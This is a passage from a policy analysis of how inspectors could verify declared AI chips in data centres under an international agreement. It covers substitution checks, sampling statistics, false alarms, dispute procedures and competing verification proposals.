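Every check described so far misses some kind of substitution, so an inspector has to combine checks that have different weaknesses. The table compares the checks, assuming that the host has prepared for the visit, the inspector has isolated the tray, and both sides trust the tools. "Catches" means the host would have to defeat the check itself to avoid detection, for example by extracting a device key. "May catch" means the check's success depends on something the inspector can't count on.

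| Substitution | Labels and sales records | Identity readout | Signed report | Speed and memory test | Fingerprint | On-site physical examination | Laboratory examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | misses | may catch | catches | catches | catches | catches | catches |
| Overstated chip | may catch | misses | may catch | catches | may catch | may catch | may catch |
| Understated chip | may catch | misses | may catch | may catch | may catch | may catch | may catch |
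| Wrong unit of the right model | may catch | misses | catches | misses | may catch | may catch | misses |
| Altered firmware | misses | misses | catches | misses | misses | misses | may catch |
| Altered board | misses | misses | misses | misses | misses | may catch | may catch |
| Altered silicon | misses | misses | misses | misses | misses | may catch | may catch |

Sales records may reveal any working substitute, because the host had to get the extra chip from somebody. They don't reveal a dummy, because they correctly show that the host bought the real chips. Fingerprints reveal a working substitute only if the host installed it after enrolment.

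The entry "catches" for the signed report against altered firmware is the most generous one. Baker and colleagues warn that firmware helps to measure itself, so malicious firmware might hide its own changes. A laboratory might then have to scan the memory that holds the earliest start-up code. The host could also restore the approved firmware before the inspectors arrive. As a remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest a counter that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware, though the chip's maker would have to build it in. They also suggest requesting signed reports at random times between inspections, but this may not work at a site that keeps its chips off outside networks.

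### Understated chips and altered silicon

An H200 declared as an H20 is marked "may catch" in six of the seven columns, but the checks are weaker than that suggests. The speed and memory test would have to rely on cache size, the host can fake the package markings, and X-rays of the two models would probably look alike. The most promising check is to look up the chip's key in the maker's records. But the maker also supplies the sales records, so it could defeat both the key check and the sales check by falsifying its records.

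Baker and colleagues suggest a way to check a chip's performance without trusting its maker. A laboratory would scan the circuits to work out how many operations the chip can do in each clock cycle, and measure the clock speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. For chip models that share a die design, this would give only an upper limit on performance, because the scans don't reliably show which units are switched off.

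An agreement could use that upper limit and count every chip as the fastest product made from its die. A GH100 would count as about 990 TFLOPS whether the host called it an H200 or an H20, so the host would gain no computing allowance by lying. But an honest owner of H20s would have nearly seven times the chips' actual matrix speed counted against its allowance, so states with many H20s would probably object.

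A similar problem has come up in arms control. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered one missile but not another that looked very similar. The parties achieved fairly high certainty after years of negotiation on a narrow subject.

Altered silicon is even harder to detect, because examining the circuits usually destroys the chip. Harack and colleagues also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so an inspector who has dismantled one H100 must assume that the others match it. On-site examination helps only if someone altered a finished chip and left traces of opening the package.

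Laboratories could work faster by examining a different layer in each of many chips at the same time, as Baker and colleagues propose. This would be a reasonable way to look for an alteration that the maker had put in every chip, but it could easily miss a single altered chip, because the laboratory would see only one of that chip's layers.

### An inspection of 10,000 chips

Suppose a host has declared 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers, with eight chips in each. On arrival, the inspector picks 150 chips at random, some by serial number and others by position, with no two from the same server. The inspector keeps each tray in sight while technicians move it to a shielded enclosure with its own power and cooling.

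All 150 chips get the quick checks, which are the label, the signed report, the speed and memory test, and a fingerprint run. The tests take a few minutes, so most of the time would go on moving, connecting and restarting the trays. If each tray took an hour, three test stations would finish in 50 hours.

Fifteen of the 150, again drawn at random, also get an on-site physical examination. Two go to a laboratory for destructive analysis. Any chip that fails a simpler check also gets a closer look, but the inspector keeps the random draws. Without them, the host would know that nobody opens a chip that passes the simpler checks.

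Testing every chip in 19 servers, 152 chips in all, would be quicker. But if the host had replaced all the chips in 25 servers, the chance of drawing at least one of those servers would be only 32 percent. Chips in the same server are likely to be all genuine or all false, so testing all eight reveals little more than testing one.

With a detection rate of *s* for each false chip, the sampling formula given earlier becomes

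1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ

With a false share *f* of 2 percent, *s* = 90 percent and a sample *n* of 150, the chance of at least one detection is about 93 percent. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* leaves *s* out of its sampling table because it assumes every check finds a flaw if there is one. The value of *s* strongly affects the result, but nobody appears to have measured it for a complete inspection.

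| False chips among 10,000 | Detection rate per chip | Chance of at least one detection in 150 | Sample needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 90% | over 99.9% | 12 |
| 200 | 90% | 93% | 127 |
| 200 | 50% | 78% | 230 |
| 50 | 90% | 49% | about 510 |
| 50 | 50% | 31% | about 920 |

The sample size an inspector needs depends on the amount of cheating that would matter. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A dozen tests would probably catch a host that took 2,000 chips from this one site. If the host instead took 50 chips from each of 40 sites, inspectors would be less likely to catch it at any one site, but they would have 40 chances to do so.

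The expensive checks cover far fewer chips. If 2 percent of the chips had altered boards, the 15 examined on site would have a 26 percent chance of including at least one of them. A laboratory examining two chips would have a 4 percent chance of finding an altered board, even if it recognised every alteration.

Sampling is also little help when one altered chip is enough to do harm. Harack and colleagues describe a single modified device that lets an outsider into a protected group of accelerators, which could expose large amounts of unencrypted data. A sample of 150 would have a 1.5 percent chance of including that device.

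### When every fake passes the same test

The formula treats each test as an independent trial, so it fails if the host has found one kind of substitute that always passes.

Suppose the 90 percent means that the checks have a 90 percent chance of working on whatever substitute the host has chosen, and otherwise miss every copy of it. The chance of detection in the example is then

0.9 × (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) ≈ 86 percent

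A larger sample can raise this to at most 90 percent. If the checks have only a 50 percent chance of working on the substitute, the result is 48 percent instead of the 78 percent in the table, and testing all 10,000 chips would raise it only to 50 percent.

Shared errors are the more realistic assumption when inspecting a state, because a state can practise in secret and, as Cankaya points out, use only methods that have proved reliable.

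Adding a different kind of check helps more than checking more chips. If two checks each have a 50 percent chance of being able to detect the substitute, and their weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that at least one works is 75 percent. For overstated chips, the weaknesses of the signed report and the speed test are nearly unrelated, because the host needs a key to pass one and fast hardware to pass the other. The checks are less independent for understated chips, since two of the better ones depend on the same maker's records.

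### Alarms at an honest site

Some genuine chips will fail. The cause may be a memory repair or a badly seated cooling plate, for example. If the checks wrongly flag 0.5 percent of genuine chips, the chance of at least one alarm among 150 at an entirely honest site is

1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰ ≈ 53 percent

An alarm is therefore weak evidence of cheating. If one site in twenty had replaced 2 percent of its chips and the other sites were honest, only about 9 percent of the sites that triggered an alarm would be cheating.

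If the inspector retests each chip that fails and counts it as suspect only if it fails again, the chance of a false alarm at the honest site falls to about 0.4 percent, assuming the errors in the two tests are independent. The chance of catching the dishonest host falls only from 93 to 91 percent, because a few false chips pass the second test.

But many harmless causes of failure will still be present when the test is repeated. A chip that fails because of an old driver will fail again with the same driver, and an unfamiliar board revision could trigger false alarms throughout a delivery. The inspector should therefore run the second test with a newer driver on a different server, and should also run it on a reference sample. If the reference sample fails too, the fault is probably in the test.

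The number of alarms is also informative, because if errors are independent, an honest site would produce four or more alarms among 150 chips less than 1 percent of the time. However, four alarms with unrelated causes would deserve more attention than forty that disappear after a driver update.

### From an anomaly to a finding

Cankaya argues that inspections lose much of their deterrent effect if a host knows it can pass off any anomaly as a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if the inspecting side treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya proposes that the parties study typical false alarms before the system goes into use and agree on a procedure that always ends by attributing the anomaly to error or malice.

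That may be too much to ask, since some anomalies will remain unexplained. Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly severe responses for such cases. The inspecting side would start by asking for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. It could then investigate the suspicious area more intensively, use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, or demand that the host switch off some of its computers until the question is settled. Penalties could be partial, to deter a host from committing many small violations that are each ambiguous.

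For a chip that fails twice, the procedure might be as follows.

1. Both sides seal the tray, so that neither can change the evidence.
2. The host explains the failure and produces its repair log and any removed parts.
3. The inspector examines the board and tests more chips from the same delivery and the same part of the hall.
4. If the doubt remains, staff from both sides examine the chip together in a laboratory.
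5. The commission records the result as a technical fault, an error in the declaration, a violation or an unresolved case.

Each step needs a deadline, because a host with something to hide would benefit from delay. The agreement also has to cover refusal. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, and an agreement on AI could make refusal a violation in itself. This would be fair only if the agreement already listed the legitimate grounds for withholding a chip.

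Inspectors should keep unresolved cases on the record. An honest site can be expected to have one occasionally, but inspectors should take larger samples from a host that accumulates them faster than others do.

### How much to rely on the chips

Researchers disagree about how much an agreement should depend on authenticating chips. Advocates of hardware-based verification want future accelerators that can sign reports about their own work and reveal any tampering. Harack and colleagues find this approach attractive because inspectors can count advanced chips, the chips come from a few suppliers, and people with modest resources would struggle to tamper with them. According to Baker and colleagues, chips with these features would give the clearest view of what a data center computes, since other methods have to infer it from outside.

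Such chips would strengthen the signed-report column of the table. A maker could put the product name and the number of enabled units in each certificate, which would help against understatement if the maker were honest. The column would still be weak in the last row, because altered silicon can sign a false report with a genuine key. To rule that out, the inspecting side would have to follow the chip's design and production. Harack and colleagues expect companies such as TSMC and NVIDIA, and their governments, to resist this because it could expose valuable secrets.

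Replacement would also be slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Cankaya takes nearly the opposite position and treats any processor that the relying side did not make and assemble at home as untrusted, even after inspection. The plan therefore relies on guards, sensors and the network monitoring described earlier. Each side then repeats a random sample of the declared work on its own equipment and compares the results.

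This makes several rows of the table less important. A dummy could not produce the declared work, and an accelerator with altered firmware could report false information about itself but could not change the inspecting side's record of its traffic. The plan would also reveal if a declared H100 did only as much work as an H20.

Understating a chip's capability remains a problem. Cankaya proposes comparing the work a site reports with the capacity of its hardware, which requires the correct speed and memory size for each chip. Declaring an H200 as an H20 would leave more than 800 TFLOPS of capacity out of the comparison.

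The host would still have to get the results of any hidden work past the monitored cables. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep secret transmissions below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, a 100-gigabyte AI model would take about 25 years to send. But the same connection could carry 125 characters of text per second, enough to send out the answers of a hidden model already running inside. Understatement is therefore more serious under this plan if the agreement is meant to stop secret use than if it is meant to stop secret training.

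The plan also starts with a system that is already running and leaves secure installation for later work. Somebody has to establish during installation that the racks contain the declared chips, because guards and cameras can't correct a false declaration that the inspectors accepted on the first day.

Baker and colleagues take a middle position. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, only one of which relies on security features in the chips. Two others use network recorders and sensors outside the chips, and the remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. They doubt that the security features of current and next-generation chips will be robust, but say existing ones might be good enough.

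The layers that rely on people are useful where the checks in the table are weakest. A specialist in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because the change requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. One of them might therefore reveal an alteration that no microscope would find. It is hard to say how likely this is, especially in a state that vets and watches its engineers. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these layers unclear.

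Harack and colleagues share much of Cankaya's pessimism about advanced chips. They would treat the accelerators as untrusted, divide them into enclosed groups, and put simpler verification devices between the groups. Both sides could inspect these devices or build them together. They think states could verify compliance with rules on data center computing within a few years if they made a serious effort.

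They are more optimistic about the inventory, and write that a host has "ample tools" to show what equipment a data center contains. This is fair for counting modules and noticing when somebody moves one. But confirming a module's identity depends on keys that a state might be able to extract. The claim also goes further than the evidence for chips that share a die, because no published test shows that an inspector can reliably tell an H200 from an H20 when the host wants them to look the same.
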